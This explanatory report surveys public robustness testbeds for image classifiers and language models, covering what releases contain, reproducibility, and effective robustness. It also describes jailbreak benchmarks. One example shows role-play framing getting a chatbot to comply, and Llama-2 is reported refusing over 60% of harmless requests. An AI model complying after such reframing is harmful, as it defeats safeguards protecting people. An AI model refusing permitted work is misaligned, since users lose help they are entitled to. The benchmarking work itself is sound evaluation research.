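# Public Testbeds in Robustness Research: What Is Released, What It Makes Comparable, and Whether Results Can Be Reproduced

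## What a robustness testbed is

A robustness testbed is a public release of trained models, test conditions and evaluation code that anyone can use to measure how well models perform when their inputs change or when someone tampers with those inputs. Two of the best-known, the ImageNet testbed and RobustBench, date from 2020 and test models that classify photographs. Researchers have since built broadly similar shared tools for language models.

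### From test sets to attacks

Machine learning fits a program, the model, to examples. To check whether what the model learned also works on new data, researchers hold back part of their data as a test set and train the model on the rest. They may use the training set however they like, and models are ranked on the test set (*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*). For instance, a spam filter trained on ten thousand old emails is tested on a thousand others, and the share it sorts correctly is its accuracy. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out when accuracy is a fair guide to future performance: the test items have to be independent of the model, there have to be enough of them, and they have to come from the same distribution as the inputs the model will meet later.

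That last condition often fails. Researchers call this distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is tested on. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the ImageNet testbed, separates natural shifts from synthetic ones. In a natural shift, the images are unedited but come from a different source, as when a plant-identification app that learned from catalogue photographs receives a snapshot taken at dusk. In a synthetic shift, a researcher adds computed fog, snow or blur to existing test images. Synthetic shifts are convenient because a researcher can define them exactly and apply them to any image. Natural shifts have no such definition, but they are the kind a model has to handle in everyday use.

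An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022), in *The worst of both worlds*, mention changes to images that the human eye cannot see. For example, someone might slightly change the pixel values in a photo of a dog so that a photo app labels it as a toaster.

Here the measurement itself becomes difficult. Suppose a classifier $f$ faces $n$ test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, and let $\Delta$ be the set of alterations that the rules allow. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define robust accuracy as the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under every allowed alteration:

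$$\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\, i : f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta\in\Delta \,\}$$

A common choice of $\Delta$ lets each colour value in the image change by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Even in this small range, nobody can check every $\delta$ for a model of realistic size. Researchers therefore run an attack, which searches for one harmful $\delta$ per image, and count the image as robust if the search fails. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. A weak attack misses errors and makes the model look more robust than it is, so a published figure for robust accuracy depends on both the model and the attack.

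A jailbreak is wording that gets a language model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a chatbot may decline to write an insulting note about a colleague, then write it once the user calls it dialogue for a play. In a 2023 exchange reprinted in the blog post *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024), the computer scientist Jessica Hullman mentioned how easily language models can be tricked into producing toxic text, along with their tendency to change an answer after a trivial rewording. The $\Delta$ and $y_i$ in the formula above have no obvious counterparts here. There is no agreed threshold between small and large changes to a sentence, and a free-form answer has no label to check it against, so a person or a program must judge whether the model complied.

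### Models times conditions

The word "testbed" is older than the work this report covers. In 1993, AI Magazine's *Vol. 14 No. 4* published an article on the design of software agents by Steve Hanks, Martha Pollack and Paul Cohen, with "Test Beds" in its title. *Hypothesis Testing for Complex Agents*, by Bryson, Lowe and Stein, came close to the present meaning by proposing a website to hold test platforms, the results people had obtained on them, and the agents that had generated those results. Including the agents is the interesting part of the proposal, because other researchers with new questions usually need the agents as well as the results.

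In current usage, then, a testbed is a released set of models, test conditions and evaluation code, often with recorded outputs, which its makers built so that others could run new comparisons on it. The results form a grid. Each row is a model, and each column is a test condition, which combines test data, a rule for altering it (possibly none) and a way of scoring. The code computes the result in each cell. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 models in 213 conditions, which makes a grid of roughly 43,000 cells. Other researchers can add a row, add a column, or look for patterns across existing cells. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) added rows by running several newer models through the ImageNet testbed's own tests to keep the comparison consistent.

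Several related resources supply part of such a grid, and people often use their names interchangeably.

| Resource | What it holds | What a newcomer still has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A fixed task with test data and a metric | Models to compare |
| Leaderboard | A public ranking of scores on a benchmark | The models behind the scores |
| Model zoo | Trained models that load through one common interface | Test conditions and scoring code |
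| Attack library | Code that runs attacks | Models worth attacking, and agreed settings |
| Evaluation harness | Software that turns test items into prompts, runs a model on them and scores the answers | The models themselves |

Freiesleben and Zezulka divide a benchmark differently, into the learning problem, the split dataset, the metric and the leaderboard. Their example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits on which current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy. Treating the leaderboard as a separate component is useful because a leaderboard can rank models that nobody has released. When RobustBench appeared, for example, its leaderboard was based on more than 120 evaluations and its model zoo offered more than 80 models, so a visitor could load most but not all of the networks on the leaderboard.

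### Three hard cases

In explaining why they thought a new resource was necessary, Croce and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts. Three of these look like testbeds and are good cases for testing the definition.

CleverHans is a software library of adversarial attacks that anyone can download and use to attack a model. Some similar libraries also include a few basic defences, but according to Croce and colleagues, they lacked up-to-date models. Two teams that use CleverHans on different models with different settings have only the tool in common. Because it supplies code for attacks but no models to run them on, CleverHans falls outside the definition of a testbed.

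The competitions at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2017 and 2018 are harder to classify. They combined models, attacks and scoring, which is everything the grid requires. A competition should count as a testbed, though an ageing one, if outsiders can still load the entries and run the scoring code after it closes, and as a leaderboard if only the final ranking survives. A deadline alone should not disqualify it, although Croce and colleagues object that the NeurIPS competitions could capture the best defences only as of their deadlines. The ImageNet testbed is also a snapshot, from 2020, and outsiders were adding models to it two years later.

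The third case is an informal testbed that nobody organised. By 2020, people who devised a new attack usually tried it on the same public models from two research groups, Madry and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, because those defences had survived many thorough evaluations. The models worked as a testbed because attacks run on the same model under the same limits could be compared directly. Croce and colleagues objected that two models per dataset are too few, and that after so many evaluations some attacks may have become good at breaking only those models. This informal testbed meets the definition in function but not in purpose or packaging. It also suggests a requirement missing from the definition, that a testbed should include enough models for results to apply beyond them.

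### Reproduction, replication and comparability

People who praise shared resources tend to say that they make results "reproducible", and the word covers at least three different properties.

Reproduction means getting the same result from the original models, data and code. Replication means getting the same finding from an independent implementation or from new data. Some authors swap the two terms, so it helps to check a paper's definitions. According to Hullman and colleagues, reproduction typically fails when tuning parameters, random seeds or computing infrastructure are unavailable to outsiders, and replication typically fails when a method depended on an undocumented detail of the first implementation. Two results are comparable when they were produced with the same test data, the same rules for altering inputs and the same scoring procedure, so that any difference between the scores,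 apart from chance, comes from the models.

A result can be reproducible and still be wrong. *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars that had all shared their full code and data, and found leakage in four of them. Leakage means that information from the test data reaches the model during training. Anyone who reruns such code gets the published accuracy, which is too high. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) cites a count of 648 papers with leakage errors across the sciences that use machine learning. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) gives a subtler example, from research on models that learn to judge how similar two items are. Papers in that area compared a new idea with older baselines while also switching to newer network layers and training procedures, and credited the idea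 with the whole improvement. Rerunning those experiments may well produce the same numbers, but the explanation for them would still be mistaken.

Replication can also succeed where reproduction is impossible. Taori and colleagues tested a model trained on 300 million images internal to Google, so outsiders cannot repeat its training. It did somewhat better on new photographs than its ordinary accuracy would predict, and so did a different model trained on an enlarged version of ImageNet. This gives some independent support to the claim that more varied training data can help, although other models with extra data showed no such gain.

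A prize contest with secret methods is the standard case of comparability without reproduction. The statistician David Donoho discusses several in his essay *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), which is also the source of the theory below. In the Netflix Challenge of 2009, and in some contests funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, all entrants worked on the same data and were ranked by a single metric, but they generally did not publish their code. Outsiders could see who had won but could not rerun the winning entry. Donoho adds that some contests are so close that a set of random tweaks can win by luck, in which case the victory would not replicate either.

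Results can also be reproducible without being comparable. Suppose two papers on defences both release complete code and models, but one allows each colour value to change by up to 8 steps and the other by up to 4. Readers can reproduce every figure in both papers exactly, but they can't tell from those figures which defence is better.

Making results comparable also does little to ensure that the measure is a good one. DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, tested many combinations of attacks and defences in a single framework. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini criticised it for, among other faults, reporting a defence's average performance over several attacks instead of its worst. An attacker needs only one attack that works, so averages can rank defences consistently but by the wrong quantity.

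### Frictionless reproducibility

Donoho's explanation of why sharing speeds up a field has become a common reference point. He identifies three practices: sharing data, sharing code in a form that lets a stranger re-run the complete workflow, and taking part in competitive challenges, each with a public dataset, a numerical measure of success, enrolled competitors and a public leaderboard. When all three are available as open services that a researcher can call from a line of code, he calls this frictionless reproducibility, and he credits it with the recent pace of machine learning.

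Under the older standard, a reader pieced together a method from a paper and partial code, ran into undocumented steps, and learned to distrust other people's results. Figures from psychology illustrate the difficulty. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) reports that one large replication analysis found 38% of shared code unusable and could reproduce only 31% of workflows. Once rerunning a result takes minutes, a researcher can start from the best existing version, change something, and post the new version and its score for others to modify, so the whole field adopts better methods faster.

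Donoho argues that all three practices are necessary by considering what happens when each one is missing. Without shared data, as in much clinical research, outsiders have nothing to run the code on. Without shared code, as in the Netflix Challenge, nobody can build on the winning entry. Without a challenge, the data and code are public, but no defined task attracts many people to improve on them. He thinks a missing challenge is the most common gap, and the organisation 2i2c has started a software project to address it by making challenges easier to host.

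The evidence that sharing speeds up a field is mostly history told by Donoho, who took part in it, and growth in computing and investment is an obvious rival explanation. He estimates that the world's computing budget has grown perhaps ten-thousandfold since smartphones arrived, and he describes billions of dollars of investment in deep learning over the same years. His best reply is that challenges in speech, fingerprint and face recognition produced steady gains decades earlier, with quite different technology. This makes the effect of sharing plausible but doesn't show how much of the recent pace it explains. The behaviour of large companies also fits the theory poorly. Recht (2026), in *Benchmarking Culture*, recalls that OpenAI's GPT-4 arrived with what he calls a press release formatted like a paper, and the model impressed people anyway. Donoho predicted in 2023 that this retreat into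 secrecy would be temporary because open research would close the gap. Three years later, the strongest language models still come from companies that keep the weights private.

In *Hopes and Limitations of Reproducible Statistics and Machine Learning*, a reply to Donoho, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) accepts the value of shared code but denies that it guarantees quality, since researchers can be entirely open and still do bad science. He also objects to Donoho's approving remark that only projects with all three practices are "truly empirical science", because almost nothing before the last few decades would meet that standard. Wonsil, Guerra and colleagues warn that push-button reproduction, in which one runs someone's code on their data, is different from understanding the method. In robustness research, for example, rerunning the code from a defence paper that used a weak attack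 will reproduce the same inflated robust accuracy.

### Where the trained models fit

Donoho's list contains data, code and challenges. A testbed also shares trained models, which do not clearly belong in any of these categories. Donoho mentions them only in passing, counting "fitted models" as part of code sharing in his remarks on language research. They fit poorly there because, on his account, sharing code lets someone repeat a workflow, whereas a checkpoint (the saved weights of a trained model) is what the workflow produced. Someone with the checkpoint can begin measuring without training the model, but cannot repeat the training from the checkpoint alone. Recht (2025), in *Metascience of pull requests*, lists open models as a separate demand alongside open data and open code, and warns that we can learn only so much from open weights when outsiders do not know what text the model was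 trained on.

In a testbed, models seem better classified as data. Researchers need a fixed set of models to test a new attack, just as they need a fixed set of images to test a new classifier. They also need a sample of models to study how accuracy and robustness are related.

If that is right, collections of models should have the same problems as datasets, and they do. The suspicion that attacks had adapted to a few heavily used defences resembles the older complaint that models adapt to overused test sets. Coverage is also a problem. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standard of its kind, but notes that RobustBench lists only models built for robustness and no ordinary ones for reference, so visitors cannot see how much accuracy on ordinary inputs a defence gave up. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* acknowledges that people may disagree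 about what counts as a representative sample of models.

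## What is released, and what each part lets others do

Suppose a team reports that its classifier gets 70% of a set of foggy street photographs right, and a second team wants to know its accuracy on the ones with a pedestrian in them. The second team can't work this out from the 70% alone. If the first team also published the model's answer for every photograph, the second team can calculate it in a few minutes, and with the model itself they can also test photographs taken in rain. Releases vary widely in which of these parts they include.

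| Part of a release | What an outsider can do with it | What still needs something else |
|---|---|---|
| Average scores | Cite them, and rank models under the conditions already tested | Checking a score or breaking it down |
| Per-item outputs | Compute new metrics without running any model | Testing a new condition |
| Checkpoints | Test old models under new conditions | Repeating or changing the training |
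| Test data | Test new models on the same items | Scoring the answers the same way |
| Scoring code | Score new answers by the same rules | Obtaining the answers |
| Software environment | Rerun the evaluation years later | Rerunning steps that relied on an online service |
| Training code | Vary the method and train a new model | Recovering the exact original model |

### Scores, outputs and checkpoints

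Average scores are easy to publish but hard to check. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* lists "N/A" for the image models BASIC and ALIGN on synthetic shifts, because their developers had not reported such a test and kept the weights private, so nobody else could run one. OpenAI released the weights of its image model CLIP, and when outsiders reran it, their results on some tests differed from OpenAI's published figures by as much as 6%. The meta-analysis also gives two ImageNet accuracies for the largest CLIP model it covers, 75.53% in one table and 76.2% in another. Readers who have only the averages cannot tell which images account for either discrepancy. For some of the corrupted-image tests in RobustBench, Croce and colleagues partly address this with a file that breaks each average down by the type and severity of the corruption.

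Per-item outputs allow more analyses, though how many depends on what each record contains. The ImageNet testbed of Taori and colleagues consists of about a billion individual predictions. One of its tests uses ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects in varied scenes and shares 113 classes with ImageNet. To compare the two fairly, the team measured ordinary accuracy on only the ImageNet images from those classes, and ignored answers outside the shared classes when scoring ObjectNet. The first step can be repeated with only a model's top answer for each image, but the second requires its score for every class. If the top answer for a photograph of a mug is "goldfish", which is not a shared class, the scorer needs the best answer among the classes that remain. Per-item outputs also let others compare two models item by item, which can detect smaller differences than comparing their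 averages.

With a checkpoint, researchers can study questions the people who trained the model never considered. Croce and colleagues measured the calibration of models that others had trained to resist attacks, meaning how well each model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of answers given with 80% confidence are right. The average calibration error of the attack-resistant models was 21%, compared with 4% for an ordinary model, and most of them were underconfident. The researchers also examined whether the models leaked information about their training data and which kinds of image they misclassified most often.

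### Data, scoring code and the rest

Test data and scoring code are of limited use without each other, especially for language models. The usual metric for jailbreaks is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a person or program decides that the attack made the model comply. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench*, a testbed described below, that this rate could change by up to 30% under older scoring rules depending on a neglected setting, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may write before its answer is scored. Two teams could therefore use the same requests and model and still publish incomparable numbers. HarmBench fixes the length at 512 tokens.

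The software environment means the libraries, their version numbers and sometimes the hardware. Small differences in the environment often do little harm. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) ran the same open models on their own machines and through a cloud company, Together AI, and attack success rates differed by at most 1 to 3%. Incompatibility is a bigger problem. In the 2022 meta-analysis, a family of image models called SLIP would not work with the ImageNet testbed's code, so the models had to be evaluated separately with the same labels. RobustBench installs the libraries it needs automatically, but such an installer is useful years later only if it specifies exact versions and those versions are still online.

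Training code lets people change a method. Along with their benchmark, Mazeika and colleagues introduced a way of training language models to keep refusing under attack. It worked better against attacks similar to the one used in training than against dissimilar ones, and they suggested that training on several kinds of attack at once might help. Anyone with the trained model can confirm the weakness, but testing the suggestion requires the training code and a fair amount of computing. The original run took 16 hours on eight A100s, a type of data-centre chip.

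### Code without weights, weights without a licence

A testbed can lack a well-documented method because no one has released a model trained with it. Distributionally robust optimization, a family of methods that train a model for the worst case among a range of possible data distributions, was an obvious candidate for the ImageNet testbed. However, Taori and colleagues knew of no released ImageNet model trained this way, so none of their 204 models represents it. They could in principle have trained one, but apart from the cost, a poor result would have been hard to interpret, since the fault might lie in the method or in their tuning. Released weights remove that ambiguity because they are the original researchers' best attempt.

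Weights are also hard to use without code. To run a checkpoint, a user must know the exact structure of the network and how to prepare each image. Croce and colleagues found that fitting even published checkpoints from other groups into one framework took considerable time, because the networks differed slightly in design and input scaling. With a model zoo, this work is done once and users don't have to repeat it.

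The owner of a file uses a licence to state what others may do with it. The models in RobustBench come under several licences. Most carry the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including in commercial products, as long as the copyright notice stays attached. Others carry a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and requires adapted versions to keep the same terms.

If a student posts a checkpoint on a personal page without a licence, other researchers will probably download it, run it and publish a score. Hosting a copy in a testbed is harder, because the safe assumption is that only the owner may redistribute the file. The testbed's organisers can ask for permission, as Croce and colleagues did for their collection. They can also link to the original, as the list of models in the ImageNet testbed paper does, though the page may disappear. Or they can list only the score,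 as RobustBench does when authors share a checkpoint for evaluation without making it public.

### Stored and regenerated test data

Researchers who test a synthetic shift can release either the altered images or code that lets each user generate them. The ImageNet testbed uses 19 types of stored corruption at five levels of severity, which makes 4.75 million images when applied to all 50,000 in the ImageNet validation set. Code that generates the images on demand removes the need to store them, and anyone can adjust it to produce a sixth level of severity.

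Corrupting ImageNet images in memory is not equivalent to using the public collection of corrupted images. A program that corrupts an image in memory loads the photograph, adds the fog or blur, and passes the result straight to the model. The public collection differs because its makers also saved each picture as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail to make files smaller, so the stored images combine fog or blur with compression. Taori and colleagues knew of earlier work in which compression had noticeably affected accuracy, so they tested both versions and kept the results separate.

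*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* lists both scores for 16 models, and every one of them did better on the images made in memory. The average difference is 3.9 percentage points. It would be 4.4 without the two SLIP models, which did not go through the testbed's own code. The averages conceal a wide spread:

| Model | Made in memory | Read from saved JPEGs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
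| FixResNeXt-101 | 72.63% | 59.63% | 13.00 |
| ViT-L-16 | 75.27% | 65.74% | 9.53 |
| ResNet-152 (SimCLR) | 63.80% | 57.42% | 6.38 |
| CLIP ViT-L-14 | 60.98% | 58.10% | 2.88 |
| ResNet trained on a subsample of ImageNet | 12.75% | 12.72% | 0.03 |

The choice of version matters for comparisons because models lose different amounts. FixResNeXt-101 leads CLIP by almost 12 points in one version and by 1.5 in the other. The SimCLR model is ahead of CLIP in memory but behind it by less than a point on disk. Two other pairs lower on the list also change places.

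It is uncertain how much of this comes from compression. Taori and colleagues wrote their own fast versions of the corruptions for use in memory, so small differences in how they are generated may contribute. The two sets also differ by one corruption each, with glass blur only in the stored set and conversion to grey only in the in-memory set. Compression is still a plausible main cause because all 16 models lost accuracy, but its effect cannot be separated from those of the other differences in the published averages. "Accuracy on corrupted ImageNet" is therefore an incomplete description, and the two versions belong in different columns of the grid. For ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected to match the original test set, the testbed likewise includes both the original files and copies saved with JPEG settings close to ImageNet's own.

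Some releases compromise between storing everything and regenerating everything. RobustBench evaluates ImageNet models on 5,000 randomly chosen images because attacking all 50,000 would take too long. Croce and colleagues published the IDs of those images, so anyone who already has ImageNet can select the same ones. Mazeika and colleagues test whether a language model will reproduce copyrighted text, which they could not simply give away. They released hashes of the text instead, which are short codes computed from it that nobody can turn back into the original. A program can use the hashes to check a model's output for the protected passages.

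### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

For jailbreaks, the altered inputs are prompts, and a release can contain either the attack prompts themselves or the program to regenerate them. HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which appeared about two months apart in 2024, differed in which of these they started with.

| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| First release | 6 February 2024 | April 2024 |
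| Test requests | 510 harmful ones, of which 110 include an image | 100 harmful ones and 100 harmless ones on the same topics |
| Attacks | Standard code for running them; stored test cases added later in February | An archive of prompts and responses; no standard attack code |
| First results | 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences | Four attack methods on four models |
| Scoring | Downloadable classifiers, and hashes for copyrighted text | An open model with a fixed prompt, and 300 hand-labelled examples |
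| Ranking | Results published with the paper | A public leaderboard that accepts submissions |

HarmBench's developers counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work on automated attacks, with so little overlap that nobody could rank the methods. They therefore supplied the whole evaluation process, from harmful request to score. They also set aside 100 requests for development and asked people not to tune attacks or defences on the other 410. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still presents HarmBench as a standard framework for such evaluations.

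The scoring models are an important part of that release. Many researchers had been using a hosted model, available only through its provider's service, to judge whether an answer was harmful. Mazeika and colleagues objected that such a model can change without warning and may be gone within a year. They trained their own classifier, and three checkpoints can now be downloaded from *Classifiers for red teaming evaluation in HarmBench*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A downloaded checkpoint does not change, so any mistakes it makes will be the same next year.

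Chao and colleagues wanted people to be able to keep adding new attacks and defences, and they built the leaderboard on RobustBench's code. They left out standard attack programs because they expected a good attack to differ from one defence to the next. The harmless requests test whether models refuse too much. For example, a request to plan a charity fraud is paired with one about businesses caught misusing donations. Without any added defence, the open model Vicuna refused 9% of the harmless requests and Meta's Llama-2 refused more than 60%. Llama-2 also resisted most of the attacks, but its high refusal rate on harmless requests makes that result less impressive.

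### Why archive attack outputs

JailbreakBench's archive holds each attack's prompts, the model's responses, the verdict on each response, and details such as how many queries the attack needed. Chao and colleagues thought it necessary because researchers could not repeat much of the earlier work. Some authors had withheld their prompts, often for fear of misuse, and others had not released their code. A website where the public collected jailbreaks had gone offline. Many experiments also relied on hosted models that providers kept updating.

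The last problem affected the project itself. In its main results, one attack succeeded 47% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. After the team released the prompts, that attack's success rate on OpenAI's models fell to about 5%, probably because OpenAI had patched the models. Because the prompts were saved, later readers can tell that the model or the service around it changed, not the attack. If the team had kept only the attack program, it would have had to generate new prompts and could not have been sure that they weren't the cause of the drop.

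Releasing test cases also saves other groups computing time. Mazeika and colleagues report that one widely used attack takes 20 minutes on an A100 to produce a single test case for a fairly small language model. At that rate, producing one case for each of HarmBench's 400 text-only requests would take about five and a half days on one chip. Downloading the stored cases takes minutes, which most helps groups with little computing power. Within two months of JailbreakBench's preliminary release, other researchers, including the team behind Google's Gemini 1.5, had used its prompts, test requests and scoring instructions.

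Stored responses let anyone with a better scoring method rescore old answers without querying the models again, even if a hosted model is no longer available.

An archive of prompts cannot show how an attacker would adapt to a new defence. Chao and colleagues tried the stored prompts on the same models with various defences added. One simple defence, which replaced each word with a synonym 5% of the time, reduced the success rate of every archived attack to 24% or less, although the best of them had reached 93% on an undefended model. That may reflect the fragility of the stored prompts more than the strength of the defence, since the prompts had been written or tuned for models without it. An adaptive attack, designed against a particular defence, might succeed much more often. Chao and colleagues therefore treat results from reused prompts as a lower bound on what the strongest attack could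 achieve. A fixed set of prompts is suitable for comparing scoring methods, or one model at two dates, but it is only a first test of a new defence.

### Versions and archives

Releases change after publication, so a citation needs a version as well as a name. HarmBench's version 1.0 followed the initial release by 20 days and added the training code, a trained model and the precomputed test cases, according to a copy of its documentation at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The first version of the JailbreakBench paper stated that HarmBench contained no attack prompts, which was true of the original release but out of date by April. Chao and colleagues later corrected the statement in a footnote. Ecosyste.ms' *JailbreakBench* page lists four releases, so two papers that both used JailbreakBench may have used different code.

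An archive keeps a particular version of a release available after its authors stop maintaining it. The HarmBench prompts are on Zenodo, which gives each deposit a permanent identifier, so readers can retrieve the same files that an earlier study used. JailbreakBench keeps its prompts in a GitHub folder, which is easier to update as a collection grows but less convenient for anyone who needs last year's contents. RobustBench stores its models on Google Drive. In the project's early days they took up 24 gigabytes, which fitted into a plan costing two dollars a month.

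Only the provider can preserve an old version of a hosted model, so outsiders can only record when and how they ran a test. JailbreakBench automatically labels each leaderboard submission with the evaluation date and whether the model ran locally or through a cloud service. Its website ranks open and closed models on separate leaderboards.

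## Comparing models against a shared population: the ImageNet testbed

Taori and colleagues argued that a more accurate classifier usually does better on all photographs, including difficult ones. This complicates a common test of new robustness methods, in which researchers train a network with and without the method and compare accuracy on a difficult test set. To find out whether the method adds anything beyond general accuracy, they also need to know how a typical model of the same accuracy would do on the same photographs, and that takes a large collection of typical models. The ImageNet testbed, with its 204 models, supplied one.

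All 204 models in the testbed sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. The main text of the paper lists 78 standard models, 86 trained or redesigned for robustness, and 30 trained on far more data than the usual ImageNet training set, for a total of only 194. The appendix labels all 204 models, 88 of them as standard. The ten missing from the main text are probably the standard networks that the team trained itself, all versions of a common design called ResNet-50.

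The standard models set the expectation for all the others, and deciding which models count as standard is partly a matter of judgement. Taori and colleagues classify networks trained with AutoAugment, which distorts the training pictures, as standard. They classify networks trained with CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training picture into another, as robustness interventions.

### Effective and relative robustness

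Write $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ for a model's accuracy on the ordinary test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ for its accuracy on the shifted one. The expected accuracy under the shift, $\beta$, comes from a straight line through the standard models:

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x)=w\,\operatorname{logit}(x)+b,\qquad \operatorname{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

Here $x$ is ordinary accuracy, and $w$ and $b$ are the slope and intercept that best fit the standard models. The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. A straight line through the raw percentages would eventually predict accuracies above 100%, whereas the logit has no upper limit. On the logit scale, going from 90% to 95% is also a bigger step than going from 50% to 55%, which suits a task where the last errors are the hardest to remove.

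Effective robustness is the distance between a model's actual accuracy under the shift and the expected one:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

A standard model should have a $\rho$ near zero. A positive $\rho$ isn't enough to make a method useful, though, because a method can raise $\rho$ while making a model worse on both test sets, as long as ordinary accuracy falls far enough. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which compares a model $f'$ that has had the treatment with the same model $f$ before it:

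$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

A method worth using should make both numbers positive.

### One pair of models, two baselines

The paper illustrates the problem with two hypothetical models. Model A's accuracy falls from 80% on the ordinary test set to 75% on the shifted one, and model B's falls from 90% to 76%. B is more accurate on both test sets, but it loses 14 percentage points, compared with 5 for A.

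Effective robustness requires a baseline, so suppose the standard models follow the line $\operatorname{logit}\beta(x)=\operatorname{logit}(x)-0.6$. Subtracting 0.6 from the logit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 0.55. Model A's odds on the ordinary test set are 4 to 1, so a typical model with the same accuracy would have odds of about 2.2 to 1 under the shift, or 68.7% accuracy. Model A's accuracy under the shift is 6.3 points higher. Model B's odds on the ordinary test set are 9 to 1, so its baseline under the shift is about 4.9 to 1, or 83.2% accuracy. Model B's accuracy under the shift is 7.2 points lower than that.

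Now suppose that the available standard models had been a different set, less robust to the shift, and that the constant had come out as −1.1.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Accuracy under the shift | 75% | 76% |
| Expected accuracy, constant −0.6 | 68.7% | 83.2% |
| Effective robustness | +6.3 | −7.2 |
| Expected accuracy, constant −1.1 | 57.1% | 75.0% |
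| Effective robustness | +17.9 | +1.0 |

Model B has gone from clearly fragile to slightly robust without changing, because its score depends on which other models people happened to release. The order of the two models is less sensitive to this. A stays ahead of B as long as the expected accuracy rises by more than one point between 80% and 90%, and it rises by more than 14 points under both baselines.

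The pair also shows why relative robustness is needed. If A were the result of applying some robustness method to B, its effective robustness would be +6.3 points under the first baseline, but its relative robustness would be −1 point, so someone who cared only about accuracy on the shifted photographs should keep B.

Taori and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of their lines by resampling the standard models at random 1,000 times and fitting a new line to each sample. This estimates how far the line might move with another sample from the same pool of models, but not with a different pool.

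Robustness can also be measured without a pool. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* calls a classifier robust if its ordinary accuracy is at least 75% and it keeps at least 90% of that accuracy under a shift. A keeps 94% and passes, while B keeps 84% and fails, whatever other models exist. But this rule brings back the confusion Taori and colleagues wanted to remove. On the first line above, a typical model keeps 86% of its accuracy if its ordinary accuracy is 80%, and 92% if its ordinary accuracy is 90%, so the second model passes only because it is more accurate to begin with.

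### What the grid showed

The paper concentrates on seven of the testbed's conditions, all of them natural shifts. They include ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, which imitates the original test set. Two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, supply two conditions each. In the easier condition, a model classifies a single frame per clip. In the harder one, it must also classify up to 20 similar neighbouring frames correctly, and one mistake counts as failure. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

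The table gives the $r^2$ of the line fitted through the standard models, where 1 means that ordinary accuracy perfectly predicts accuracy under the shift. For the remaining models, the other columns give the correlation between effective robustness on the natural shift and robustness to synthetic changes.

| Natural shift | Fit of the line ($r^2$) | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to attacks |
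|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.00 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | 0.95 | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, neighbouring frames | – | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, neighbouring frames | – | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A | Two separate lines | 0.02 | −0.12 |

The fits are close. Networks with very different designs all lose almost exactly as much accuracy on ImageNetV2 as their ImageNet accuracy predicts. People do about equally well on both datasets, so bad labels or unrecognizable images are unlikely to explain the drop. YTBB-Robust has the loosest fit, perhaps because it has only 2,530 images and its categories match ImageNet's poorly.

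ImageNet-A behaves differently because its makers chose photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong. Models less accurate than a ResNet-50 do little better than guessing. Above that level, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. This selection method evidently produces a test that is hard for the ResNet-50 and less accurate models, but much easier for more accurate ones.

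Taori and colleagues emphasise the correlations on ImageNetV2, where robustness to corruptions accounts for only about 6% of the variation in effective robustness ($0.24^2$) and robustness to attacks for almost none. However, effective robustness varies little on ImageNetV2, with nearly all the models between −1.4 and +2.1 points. The paper's summary, that synthetic robustness is at most weakly correlated with natural robustness, fits the results on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A but fits the video results poorly. Networks trained to resist attacks were on average 6.7 points above the line on the neighbouring frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 points above it on those of YTBB-Robust.

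Those networks still weren't a good choice for video. Among the versions of ResNet-50, which can be compared directly with the untreated network, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust. The training made predictions steadier from frame to frame but reduced accuracy so much that the untreated network classified more clips correctly.

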